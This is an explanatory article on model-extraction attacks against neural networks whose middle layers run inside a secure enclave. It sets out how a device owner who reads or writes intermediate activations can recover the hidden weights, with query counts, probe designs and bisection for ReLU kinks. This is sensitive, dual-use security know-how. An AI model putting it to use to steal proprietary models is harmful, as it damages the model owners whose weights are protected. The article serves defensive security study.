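# Crafted intermediate activations as queries to a shielded middle segment of a neural network

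## What is a shielded middle segment, and what can the device's owner send into it?

A partitioned model is a neural network whose layers are split between two parts of the same device. Some run inside a trusted execution environment (a TEE, or enclave), an area of the hardware whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. The others run on an open processor, usually a GPU, where the device's owner can inspect everything. Companies consider this arrangement when they ship a model to phones, cameras or cars and don't want a customer or competitor to steal the trained weights.

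A shielded middle segment has exposed layers before and after it. The device's owner can't access the segment's weights but controls the memory that its inputs and outputs pass through. An owner who wants to copy the shielded layers can therefore run ordinary data through the model and record the segment's outputs, or write numbers directly into the segment. The second option is clearly more powerful, but it is much less certain that it requires fewer queries.

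### Why anyone splits a model

Enclaves run neural networks much more slowly than GPUs do. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran three image classifiers on a desktop computer, once entirely inside Intel's SGX enclave and once entirely on the GPU. The GPU's throughput was roughly 40 to 75 times higher.

They are also small. On the microcontrollers that Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, work with, secure memory comes to tens of kilobytes. Phones have far more, but the models for phones have grown too. *TZ-LLM* (2025) puts the memory demand of a language model at 8.4 GB, while *FlexServe* (2026) reports that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB had 8.83 GB in use right after start-up. TrustZone, the enclave technology on Arm chips, can also mark only a few contiguous stretches of memory as secure, and the phone's AI accelerator normally sits outside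 it. Some GPUs now have enclaves of their own, which would remove the problem, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, find mature support mostly on recent Nvidia server hardware. (Both phone papers try to protect the whole language model with TrustZone anyway. If designs like theirs spread, there will be no boundary in the middle of the network to attack.)

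*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) observes that most designs for small devices run only part of the model inside the enclave. Designers disagree about which part. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve earlier systems, only two of which keep intermediate layers in the enclave. One of the two, *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022), picks operations at random, which scatters the shielded parts through the network. A single unbroken run of middle layers is therefore a simplified case, though Zhang and colleagues draw almost exactly that to illustrate the category, and it makes what the owner can do easiest to see.

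### One inference through four layers

A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. An activation function usually follows, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A convolution is also a linear layer that applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image.

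Suppose a four-layer model is used to determine whether the heating is working from the readings of two thermometers on the same indoor wall. Layers 2 and 3 are in the enclave.

| Layer | Where it runs | What it computes | Result for readings (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU | h₁ = max(0, x₁); h₂ = max(0, x₂); h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | (2, 1, 3) |
| 2 | enclave | u₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₃ + 2); u₂ = max(0, h₂ + h₃ − 1) | (1, 3) |
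| 3 | enclave | v₁ = max(0, 2u₁ − u₂); v₂ = max(0, u₁ + u₂) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | GPU | s₁ = 3v₁ + v₂; s₂ = v₁ + 2v₂ | (4, 8), so class 2 |

The owner sees (2, 1, 3) go into the enclave and (0, 4) come out, but not the pair (1, 3), which stays inside. An activation is a list or block of numbers that one layer sends to the next, and a query is one pass of an activation through the shielded segment.

The thermometers' readings are never below zero and, because the thermometers hang side by side, never more than a degree apart. The natural queries the owner can send, meaning those that come from real data, therefore all have the form (a, b, a + b) with a and b nearly equal, and lie in a thin strip of three-dimensional space. More generally, natural distributions tend to concentrate on a low-dimensional manifold of the input space, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *High Accuracy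 and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

The owner can also ignore the thermometers and type in readings. The pair (5, −3) makes no sense as indoor temperatures, but layer 1 turns it into (5, 0, 2), which no real reading would give. The reachable set consists of all activations that some model input can produce, whether or not that input is sensible. It is much larger than the strip but still has a definite shape, because the third number never exceeds the sum of the first two and equals it when both readings are positive.

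Finally, the owner can skip layer 1 and send the enclave (0, 0, 1). No pair of readings produces this, because if the first two numbers are zero, neither reading is positive, so their sum can't be positive either. Readings can't produce (1, 1, 0) either, and they can't produce (−1, 0, 0) because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. These are crafted activations, and layers 2 and 3 process them like any others. For (0, 0, 1), the segment returns (2, 1).

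In real networks, the gap between the second kind of query and the third depends on where the boundary lies. A standard colour image for ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, holds 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and the first convolution expands them to 802,816. Right after that layer, the reachable set can fill only a small part of the available space. Some blocks later, the activation has shrunk to 100,352 numbers, fewer than the image had, so counting dimensions no longer shows that any activations are unreachable. Negative values are still unreachable there, because each block ends in a ReLU.

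### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four aims, from hardest to easiest.

Exact extraction means recovering the same weights, which is impossible for a ReLU network from inputs and outputs alone. Doubling u₁'s incoming weights and any bias, then halving the weights that layer 3 applies to u₁, changes the segment's weights but not its outputs. Swapping u₁ and u₂ along with their weights also leaves the outputs unchanged.

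A copy is functionally equivalent to the original if it gives the same output on every allowed input, whatever its weights. Fidelity measures how well the copy agrees with the original, including on the original's mistakes, over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, usually real data. Task accuracy measures only how well the copy does the job, so an accurate copy can still disagree with the original on hard cases. Fidelity and accuracy remain standard measures in the field, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025).

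In the thermometer model, a copy can have perfect fidelity without functional equivalence. It could replace u₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₃ + 2) with max(0, 2 − h₂). The two agree on every real reading, because h₃ is then h₁ + h₂, so a thief with only real readings could never tell them apart. But on the typed-in pair (5, −3), the original gives 5 and the replacement gives 2.

For a segment in the middle of a network, "every allowed input" could mean every activation in the reachable set or every activation that can be sent to the segment directly. If layer 2 had a third neuron, max(0, h₃ − h₁ − h₂), it would be zero on the whole reachable set and so would never affect the model. On the crafted activation (0, 0, 1), it would equal 1. A copy without that neuron would therefore be functionally equivalent as part of the model but not as a stand-alone segment. Equivalence within the model should be enough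 for most thieves, so some of what crafted activations can reveal is of no use to them.

### Reading and writing at the boundary

A device's owner may have read access to the shielded segment without write access, or the reverse. Read access lets the owner see the segment's input and output. Write access lets the owner give the segment any input, without having to find a model input that produces it.

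| | No write access | Write access |
|---|---|---|
| **No read access** | Feeds inputs to the whole model and sees its final answer | Puts crafted activations into the segment and sees only the model's final answer |
| **Read access** | Feeds inputs to the whole model and sees what enters and leaves the segment | Puts crafted activations into the segment and sees exactly what comes out |

The top left cell describes a model that sits entirely in the enclave, which is the standard that partition schemes are meant to match. The top right describes a segment that runs to the end of the network. The owner can write its input but gets back only what the app displays. All 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked returned a label with no confidence score. In the thermometer model, the owner would learn "class 2", where read access would have given (0, 4).

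The table separates reading from writing because an owner with both powers will surely beat an owner with neither, and reading alone might explain the whole difference. A fair test of writing is to compare the cells in the bottom row, which differ only in whether the owner can write.

For read access, the owner needs only the segment's output from the device. The weights of layer 1 are unencrypted on the GPU, so the owner can copy them to a laptop, run any photograph or thermometer reading through them, and get the segment's exact input, up to rounding, without using the enclave. In a plain partition, the owner can easily read the output too, because layer 4 runs on the GPU and needs its input in readable form.

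Write access requires control of the device's software, because the owner must replace the tensor after layer 1 produces it and before the enclave reads it. The system that Shen and colleagues built allows this, since its enclave and GPU exchange activations through shared memory that SGX does not protect. Oesch and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only choose inputs and observe outputs from those who control the operating system or a driver. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between input-level and execution-level adversaries.

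### What published threat models grant

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. These assumptions differ a lot between the attacks and defences in this field.

The most modest attacker is passive. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker reads disguised weights from GPU memory and compares them with a public model that the private one was derived from, without running any queries. The classifiers rebuilt this way agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5% of test inputs. The scheme they attacked disguises weights outside the enclave, so the result is not evidence about layers that stay inside.

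Zhang and colleagues add queries to the whole model, but limit them to fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, which is under 500 images for CIFAR-10, one of their datasets. Probably only a counter inside the protected software could hold a device's owner to such a limit. Kiri and colleagues build something similar, in which the model's provider authorises a set number of inferences. Mao and colleagues set no limit. Their attacker controls everything outside the enclave, sees what enters and leaves it, and may run any number of queries with arbitrary inputs. These inputs still go to the whole model, so in a network with a shielded middle they would stay within the reachable set.

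*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) assumes an attacker with full write access, who can observe, intercept and modify all traffic between the enclave and the GPU. Shen and colleagues had earlier assumed an attacker who could manipulate anything outside the enclave, but they worried that tampering would make the model give wrong answers, for instance in a self-driving car. Work on models split between a device and a server has the same emphasis. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026), the attacker rewrites the features on their way to the server to cause a confident misclassification, not to copy the model.

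Some threat models don't make clear whether the attacker can send crafted activations. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the attacker control of everything except the enclave, but assume that the system detects changes to parameters or inference results. A crafted activation is an altered intermediate value, which is not obviously a parameter or an inference result.

### When the owner cannot write

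Masking the values that cross the boundary removes most of the owner's control over what enters the segment. In the simplest version, the enclave adds a secret random number to each value before releasing it to the GPU, and removes the effect when the result comes back. If the owner substitutes a chosen tensor for that result, the unmasking shifts it by an amount only the enclave knows. The owner can still change a hidden value by a known amount, since adding 5 to a masked result adds 5 to the true one. This is a reason to pair masks with checks on the GPU's work, as Zhang and colleagues do. Multiplying by a secret factor, as Shen and colleagues do, is a weaker mask because an owner who got past their checks could still choose the direction of an activation, though not its length.

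Additive masks also change the architecture. They can be removed after a matrix multiplication but not after a ReLU, so the designer has to put the ReLUs inside the enclave and leave only linear operations outside. The plain middle segment in the thermometer example cannot use these masks, because complete layers run in the open on either side of it.

In the other case, the segment starts at the model's input, as in the fairly common scheme of shielding the first few layers. The owner can then choose the segment's input directly, because they can give the model any input. If layer 1 of the thermometer model moved into the enclave, the owner could neither send nor see the activation (0, 0, 1).

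## How many queries does one shielded linear or convolutional layer need?

The easiest segment to copy is a single linear layer whose outputs leave the enclave before any ReLU. A designer would rarely shield so little, but longer segments are made of layers like it. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) use this case in *SLIP-SEC* to explain why a naive split between a trusted and an untrusted machine fails. Ordinary runs of the model produce enough linear equations to solve for the hidden weights, so the attacker doesn't have to craft inputs.

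### Counting the equations

Suppose the layer has d inputs and, for now, one output neuron. It computes y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, which contains d + 1 hidden numbers. Each query gives the owner one equation in those numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. This holds exactly when the activations are affinely independent, meaning that putting a 1 in front of each (to multiply the bias) gives d + 1 linearly independent vectors. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives this as its example of a model that is easy to steal. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists equation-solving as a separate class of attack.

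Adding output neurons doesn't increase the number of queries. Each neuron has its own weights and bias, but every query returns all the outputs at once, so the owner can use the same activations to solve a linear system for each neuron. A layer with 512 inputs takes 513 queries whether it has two outputs or 2,048. With 2,048 outputs, the owner recovers more than a million parameters from those queries.

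Suppose the enclave in the thermometer model held only layer 2 and released its outputs before the ReLU. The layer has three inputs, so four queries should be enough. The readings (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) reach the layer as (2, 1, 3), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3), and the layer's first neuron returns 1, 1 and 0. The nonsensical reading (5, −3) reaches the layer as (5, 0, 2), and the neuron returns 5. Only w = (1, 0, −1) with b = 2 fits all four outputs, which matches the neuron's formula, h₁ − h₃ + 2.

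Crafted activations can't reduce the number of queries below d + 1, because d equations in d + 1 unknowns always leave at least one degree of freedom, but they do make the algebra trivial. If the owner sends all zeros, the layer returns its biases. If the owner sends a tensor with a single 1 in position i, the layer returns the weights on input i plus the biases. This takes one query for the biases and one for each input, or d + 1 in total. Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, read off parameters this way in an attack on secure inference, a family of cryptographic protocols in which a client gets a prediction without either side seeing the other's data or weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a version that takes the difference between two outputs.

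The owner needs roughly half as many queries when the weights are small integers, as they often are in models for phones. If two weights are whole numbers between −8 and 7 and the owner already knows the bias, the activation (1, 16) lets the owner compute w₁ + 16w₂ and work out both weights from it. This requires the enclave to release the exact sum, but many models with integer weights round it first.

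### Known inputs are enough

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested the 513-query case almost exactly. The target was a text classifier consisting of BERT, a public language model, with one private linear layer on top. The attacker could run any sentence through BERT locally, and so knew the private layer's inputs but could not choose them freely. The target returned log-probabilities, which determine the layer up to a shift that never changes the classifier's answers.

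The smaller BERT feeds 512 numbers to the private layer, and 513 sentences from a sentiment task's test set were enough to copy that layer. The copy agreed with the original on every validation input. The larger BERT feeds 768 numbers to the layer and took 769 sentences. A harder task with three classes took about twice as many queries as the layer had inputs, still with perfect agreement.

The attack depended on knowing the inputs accurately. When the target's developer had also retrained the BERT part, the attacker could compute the private layer's inputs only approximately. Agreement on the sentiment task then fell to 83% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller, even with 1,821 queries. The owner of a device with a shielded middle segment doesn't have this problem because they have the exact front layers.

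Badly designed inputs can even increase the number of queries needed. *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Potluri and Ho, 2023) considers an attacker who uses a chip's test circuitry to read the output of every layer. An earlier attack through the same circuitry used inputs designed to isolate one weight at a time. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers, it needed 471,882 queries and still failed, because its solver could not find inputs that isolated the weights of one whole layer. Jiang and colleagues instead sent 785 random images and solved for every layer by least squares. Their copy classified 97.21% of test images correctly, the same as the original. The networks used the sigmoid activation function, which is invertible, so the attacker could recover each layer's linear result from its output.

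### Convolutions need far fewer queries

A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels has 576 weights and one bias per filter, or 577 unknowns. It applies the same 577 numbers at every position, so if the input is 56 × 56 and zero padding keeps the output the same size, one query gives 3,136 equations per filter. One query is enough if its patches, each with a 1 prepended for the bias, span all 577 dimensions.

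It is easy to build a tensor that does this. The attacker puts a single 1 in each channel, at a different position for each, and keeps the positions at least three apart in one direction or the other. The 3×3 block of outputs around each 1 then contains that channel's nine weights, in reverse order and with the bias added. Any output far from all the 1s is the bias alone. A 56 × 56 map has room for 324 such positions, and the layer needs 64. (Chen and Fan also space out their nonzero values by the width of the kernel, but they fill one channel at a time to get repeated readings of the same weights.)

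Because one such tensor exists, almost any tensor works. The ones that fail all satisfy certain polynomial equations, which random numbers satisfy with probability zero. This argument doesn't cover photographs, whose neighbouring patches look alike. If a photograph leaves a channel at zero across the whole map, it can't reveal that channel's weights. When solving for the last layer of a small ReLU network, Jagielski and colleagues similarly require each hidden neuron to be active in at least one query.

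Deeper layers need more queries because they have more channels and smaller maps. For the typical 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-18, counting equations gives these minimums:

| Input channels | Map size | Unknowns per filter | Equations per filter from one query | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 56 × 56 | 577 | 3,136 | 1 |
| 128 | 28 × 28 | 1,153 | 784 | 2 |
| 256 | 14 × 14 | 2,305 | 196 | 12 |
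| 512 | 7 × 7 | 4,609 | 49 | 95 |

The minimums apply to both natural and crafted tensors. In the last row, the method with a single 1 per channel takes 128 queries, more than the minimum, because only four well-spaced positions fit on a 7 × 7 map.

### When real data leave directions out

The real activations entering a fully connected layer may all lie in a subspace with r dimensions, where r is smaller than d. The attacker can then learn everything that natural queries can reveal from at most r + 1 suitably chosen ones. Every other real activation is a weighted sum of those already sent, with weights that add up to 1, so the layer's output is the same weighted sum of the recorded outputs. The copy therefore matches the layer exactly on all real data, which is full fidelity.

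It isn't functionally equivalent, because the attacker can add any vector perpendicular to the subspace to any row of W without changing the output on real data. In the thermometer model, the three sensible readings above are consistent with w = (t, t − 1, −t) and b = 2 for any t. Setting t = 1 gives the true neuron, and t = 0 gives the earlier lookalike, 2 − h₂. The fourth query determines t, and it came from a typed-in reading, so in this case the owner can complete the copy without writing at the boundary.

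An attacker who wants only fidelity can need fewer queries with natural inputs than with the obvious crafted ones. Sending a 1 in each position in turn takes d + 1 queries, which also measure the layer's response in directions that never occur in real data. An attacker with write access could avoid these extra measurements by first finding the subspace that contains the real data, which can be done on a laptop without any queries.

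It is harder to say how often real activations leave directions out. The activation manifold is low-dimensional, but it may curve enough to span the whole space. For example, the points (t, t²) form a one-dimensional curve, but any three of them are affinely independent, so three queries from the curve determine a linear layer on the whole plane.

Jiang and colleagues found both situations. In the digit classifier with three hidden layers, the inputs to the third layer spanned only 46 of 65 dimensions (including one for the bias), and those to the fourth spanned 31 of 33. In a network with four hidden layers, the third layer's inputs spanned 107 of 129 dimensions, but the fourth and fifth had full rank again because the activation function between layers had bent the flat set. Where the equations had many solutions, the attack took the one with the smallest weights. Neither copy lost any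 test accuracy, although neither was functionally equivalent to the original. The queries were random images and many sigmoids were stuck near 0 or 1, so the ranks could be quite different with photographs and ReLUs.

### Rounding and noise

So far the outputs have been exact. Real outputs contain rounding errors, and a defender may add noise. Let X be the query matrix, with one row per query and a leading 1 in each row, and let θ hold one neuron's bias and weights. The owner observes y = Xθ + e, where e is the error. Least squares picks the θ̂ that fits the observations best, and its error satisfies

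‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ ‖e‖ / σ_min,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of X. The singular values measure how strongly the queries vary along a set of perpendicular directions, and σ_min belongs to the direction they cover worst. If natural activations barely vary in some direction, small output errors can turn into large weight errors.

Suppose a neuron has weights (2.7, 1.2) and no bias, and the enclave rounds outputs to one decimal place. The four activations below have almost the same length.

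| | Two correlated natural activations | Two orthogonal crafted activations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1) | (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4) |
| Singular values | 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.4 and 1.4 |
| Exact outputs | 3.876 and 3.846 | 3.78 and 1.68 |
| Rounded outputs | 3.9 and 3.8 | 3.8 and 1.7 |
| Recovered weights | (4.44, −0.56) | (2.71, 1.21) |

The estimate from the natural queries has the wrong sign for the second weight. More natural queries would improve it only slowly. If the errors are independent, repeating the same spread of natural activations N times raises σ_min by a factor of √N, so going from 0.02 to 1.4 would take about 4,900 times as many queries. Write access therefore reduces the number of queries needed, potentially by a large factor.

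This saving helps only an attacker who wants the weights, however. On the realistic activation (1, 1), the original neuron gives 3.9 and the bad copy gives 3.89. The errors in the two weights almost cancel, because the copy is wrong mainly in a direction in which real data hardly vary. For least squares in general, if the errors are independent with variance s², the expected mean squared prediction error over the queried activations is s²(d + 1)/N. This doesn't depend on the singular values of X, provided X has full rank, so poor conditioning does little harm to fidelity as long as future data resemble the queries.

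Whether conditioning matters depends on the number format. The condition number, σ_max/σ_min, is 99 for the natural pair and 1 for the crafted pair. As a rule of thumb, a condition number of 1,000 can remove three significant digits of accuracy. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven digits, which would leave the attacker about four, but 16-bit numbers in the common half-precision format have only about three to begin with. Even without write access, the attacker can reduce the problem by computing the activations of thousands of images on their own machine and sending only the images whose activations differ most.

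In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can read activations only in shuffled order, and matches up the entries by making all the queries nearly identical. This leaves X very badly conditioned. For a model whose widest layer has 2,048 inputs, the attack used 32,768 queries, 16 times the theoretical minimum, and discarded every singular value more than ten million times smaller than the largest. The recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01 on the paper's measure. Less precise arithmetic sometimes gave better results, because its larger rounding errors made the queries more varied. Ordinary inputs would differ from one another far more, so the factor of 16 is a poor guide to how many natural queries an attacker would need.

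Deliberate noise is a weak defence for a linear layer with visible outputs, since least squares averages it out. The BAYHENN scheme randomised the weights and let clients see the intermediate results. *Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) recovered all the parameters of its single-layer version using a client that followed the protocol. Recovering a whole model of comparable quality required either a client that broke the protocol or more queries.

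### How much comes from reading

Choosing inputs matters much more when the attacker sees only predicted labels, which *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes as the situation that partition schemes aim for. Suppose a model with one input outputs "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, learning the threshold to an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random examples, but only about log(1/ε) with binary search. For a 1% error rate, this is roughly 100 labels compared with 7.

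If the owner can instead read the number y = wx + b that the model compares with zero, any two different inputs give the threshold exactly, so binary search is unnecessary. Similarly, in 512 dimensions, 513 affinely independent activations are enough, no matter who chose them. For a single linear layer, nearly all of the reduction in queries therefore comes from reading the layer's outputs. Being able to write its input activations mainly improves coverage and conditioning, and a thief who only wants a working copy can usually do without those improvements.

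## What do nonnegative inputs and ReLU outputs hide?

A ReLU before the shielded layer makes every real activation nonnegative, and a ReLU after it sets the layer's negative results to zero before the owner can read them. Restricting the owner to nonnegative inputs does not by itself add queries, because the all-zeros and single-1 tensors that determine a linear layer have no negative entries. The ReLU on the outputs does add queries, and how many depends heavily on which activations the owner sends.

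### Where the ReLU runs

In the thermometer model, the ReLU at the end of layer 1 runs on the GPU, where the owner can overwrite its output. If the owner writes in a −1, it reaches layer 2's weights unless the enclave checks for negative entries.

If the enclave instead starts with the ReLU, as it must under additive masking, it turns any negative entry, such as the −1, into 0 before applying any weights. The owner therefore learns only what a 0 in the same place would have shown.

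### Neurons that never switch

Consider three neurons with two inputs each, followed by a ReLU whose output the owner can read.

| Weights and bias | Behaviour on nonnegative inputs | What nonnegative queries leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| w = (−1, −2), b = −0.5 | Never active: the output is always 0 | All three numbers, except that none is positive |
| w = (1, 2), b = 0.5 | Always active: the output is h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.5 | Nothing |
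| w = (1, −1), b = 0 | Active only where h₁ is larger than h₂ | Nothing, but only queries with h₁ > h₂ give equations |

On nonnegative inputs, a neuron is never active if its weights and bias are all zero or negative, and always active if they are all zero or positive. Any other neuron is active on some nonnegative inputs and inactive on others.

An owner who can send negative entries can recover even the neuron that never activates on real inputs. It returns 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the activations (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and (−1, −1), and only w = (−1, −2) with b = −0.5 fits all three results. But real activations have no negative entries, so this neuron contributes zero to every real result and a thief can leave it out.

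Always-active neurons are different because a copy does need them. If a further hidden layer adds up their outputs before anything leaves the enclave, the owner can't recover the neurons one by one. For example, h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.5 and 3h₁ + h₂ add up to 4h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.5. No nonnegative query shows how that total divides between the two neurons, but the copy only needs the total. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (Steinwart, 2019) makes the same point for networks with one input, where a single neuron can replace all those that behave linearly over the range of the data.

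In a wide layer, hardly any neuron has 513 numbers of the same sign, so few are stuck over the whole nonnegative region. Many more are stuck over the inputs that occur in practice. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that never switch on for any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Removing or merging these neurons eliminated about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections in digit classifiers, without changing the output for any such image. The classifiers had been trained with a penalty on large weights, which may have increased the number of stuck neurons.

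Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, use a looser definition, calling a neuron dead if it is active with probability at most ε on a chosen input distribution, and persistent if it is inactive with probability at most ε. If ε is below 1/N, an attacker with N queries will probably never see such a neuron switch. In the 20-layer image classifiers they trained, the probability of the rarest state fell roughly exponentially with depth. They could treat dead neurons as zero, but missing even one persistent neuron caused errors when recovering later layers.

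The same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, later built an attack that recovered every neuron except the dead and almost-dead ones. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they report that the copied networks gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs. This supports leaving dead neurons out, although the networks had only 16 neurons per layer and the test inputs were random noise, not images.

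### Every zero costs an equation

When a neuron is active, its output y gives the equation w·h + b = y, but when it is inactive, the owner learns only that w·h + b is at most zero. To solve for a neuron's weights w and bias b, the owner therefore needs d + 1 affinely independent queries on which that neuron is active.

The switching neuron with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 returns 0 for the activations (0, 0) and (0, 1), and these outputs don't determine its weights or bias. It returns 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (2, 0), so the first weight is 1 and the bias is 0. It returns 1 for (2, 1), so the second weight must be −1. The owner could measure this negative weight only by making the other input large enough to keep the neuron active.

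Suppose the owner sends random probes whose entries are as likely to be negative as positive. If the biases are small, each neuron is active on about half the probes, so solving for its d weights and bias takes about 2(d + 1) probes. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons, about 1,200 probes will almost certainly give every neuron the 513 equations it needs.

Probes in opposite pairs do this without relying on chance. The owner sends a tensor with a single large entry t, then the same tensor with −t. If t times the weight is larger in magnitude than the bias, the neuron is active on at least one probe in the pair. The weights require 2d probes, and one more opposite pair gives the remaining equation for the bias.

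Mathematicians have studied the same algebra in reverse, asking when a ReLU layer's outputs determine its inputs. Here the owner's probes correspond to the known weights, and a neuron's secret weights correspond to the unknown input. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) includes a proof that fewer than 2k ReLU outputs can't determine every list of k numbers, and that 2k outputs can if their weights come in opposite pairs. According to *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026), a layer with random Gaussian weights needs about 6.7 outputs per unknown to determine every possible input. So it would take a fixed set of about 6.7d Gaussian probes to determine the weights of every possible neuron without a bias. Roughly 2d probes are enough in practice because a layer with a few thousand neurons is very unlikely to contain the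 worst case.

Crafted activations can require far fewer than half as many queries as natural inputs. If a neuron with 512 inputs is active on 1% of photographs, a thief needs about 51,300 photographs to collect 513 equations, but only 1,026 probes in opposite pairs. The reduction is largest for rarely active neurons, but these matter least for fidelity, because getting a neuron like this one wrong causes mistakes on at most 1% of photographs.

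Some networks use PReLU, which multiplies negative results by a learned slope s instead of replacing them with zero. If the owner reads a negative output y directly, then w·h + b = y/s, which is linear in the unknowns w, b and 1/s. So d + 2 suitable queries are enough to find them, provided some outputs are positive and some negative. PReLU can make extraction harder where further hidden layers mix the outputs. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that it defeats an earlier method of determining the signs of neurons, because that method depends on the ReLU blocking negative values.

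### Why dense nonnegative probes work badly

Suppose the enclave rejects or clips negative entries. If the owner filled every position with a random number between 0 and 1, some neurons would almost never be active.

To see why, let the entries be independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Before the ReLU, the neuron's result is z = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b. Its mean is μS + b, where S is the sum of the weights, and its standard deviation is σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the bias is small, the mean of z therefore lies

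μS / (σ‖w‖)

standard deviations from zero. For entries spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ/σ is about 1.73. When S is strongly negative, z is below zero for nearly every probe, however the individual entries vary.

*Linearly Constrained Weights* (Kutsuna, 2024) calls this effect activation shift and demonstrates it with 100 random neurons and 100 random inputs between 0 and 1. A heat map of the preactivations shows horizontal stripes because each neuron's values tend to stay on one side of zero. With independent random weights, S/‖w‖ roughly follows a standard normal distribution. About 9% of neurons should then be active on fewer than one probe in 100, and another 9% on more than 99 in 100.

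Training can push the sums of a network's filter weights further towards one sign. Gamba, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) measured these sums in image classifiers in *Hyperplane Arrangements of Trained ConvNets Are Biased*. In AlexNet, training on ImageNet photographs pushed the filters in every layer after the first strongly towards negative sums. In VGG19, a deeper network, some layers became strongly biased towards positive sums instead.

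Even a slightly negative average weight matters when a filter has many weights. Suppose the 576 weights of a 3×3 filter over 64 channels have an average that is below zero by a tenth of their root-mean-square size. Then S = −2.4‖w‖, and the mean of z is about 4.2 standard deviations below zero, so the filter is active on roughly one patch in 62,000. A 56 × 56 map has 3,136 patches, so the owner needs about 20 queries per equation and more than 11,000 for all 577 unknowns, compared with one query if there were no ReLU.

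Sparse probes largely solve this problem. If k randomly chosen entries are 1 and the rest are 0, z is a sum of k weights. Its mean is proportional to k but its standard deviation only to √k, so the mean lies about √(k/d) × S/‖w‖ standard deviations from zero. For the same filter, nine nonzero entries per patch put the mean only 0.3 standard deviations below zero, and the filter is active on about 38% of patches. With one nonzero entry, it is active for every positive weight, or about 46% of the time. The owner can measure the negative weights by adding a second nonzero entry at a position with a known positive weight, as in the two-input example.

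This advantage holds over dense random probes but not over photographs. Real activations also have a nonzero mean after a ReLU, as *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) notes, but training has shaped the weights and biases to suit them. A neuron that contributes to the model's answers must be active on some real inputs.

### How to locate a kink

A kink is the point at which a neuron switches between zero and active. It is easy to find if the owner can read each neuron's output separately. For example, along the line (t, 1), the neuron with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 returns 2 at t = 3 and 1 at t = 2. Extending the straight line through these outputs gives zero at t = 1, where the kink is.

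A search is necessary when the enclave mixes several neurons' outputs before releasing them. The thermometer model's second output is v₂ = max(0, u₁ + u₂). Since u₁ and u₂ are never negative, the outer ReLU has no effect and v₂ is just their sum. Suppose the owner sends the crafted activations (0, 0, t) and reads only v₂:

- At t = 0, v₂ is 2 and falls by 1 for each unit of t.
- At t = 3, v₂ is 2 and rises by 1 for each unit of t.
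- At t = 1.5, halfway between, v₂ is 1 and doesn't change with t.

The owner measures each slope with two nearby queries. The slope changes between 0 and 1.5 and again between 1.5 and 3, so each interval contains a kink. If an interval contains only one kink, it lies where the straight lines from the two ends meet. The lines 2 − t and 1 meet at t = 1, and the lines 1 and t − 1 meet at t = 2. The owner can check each prediction with one query at that point. If a prediction fails, the interval contains more than one kink, and the owner halves the interval again.

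This is bisection, and versions of it appear in both *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* and *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021). Each halving takes about two queries. Narrowing an interval from length 8 to length one millionth by halving alone would take 23 steps, or about 46 queries. The method can miss kinks whose effects cancel, because the slopes at the two ends of the interval are then equal.

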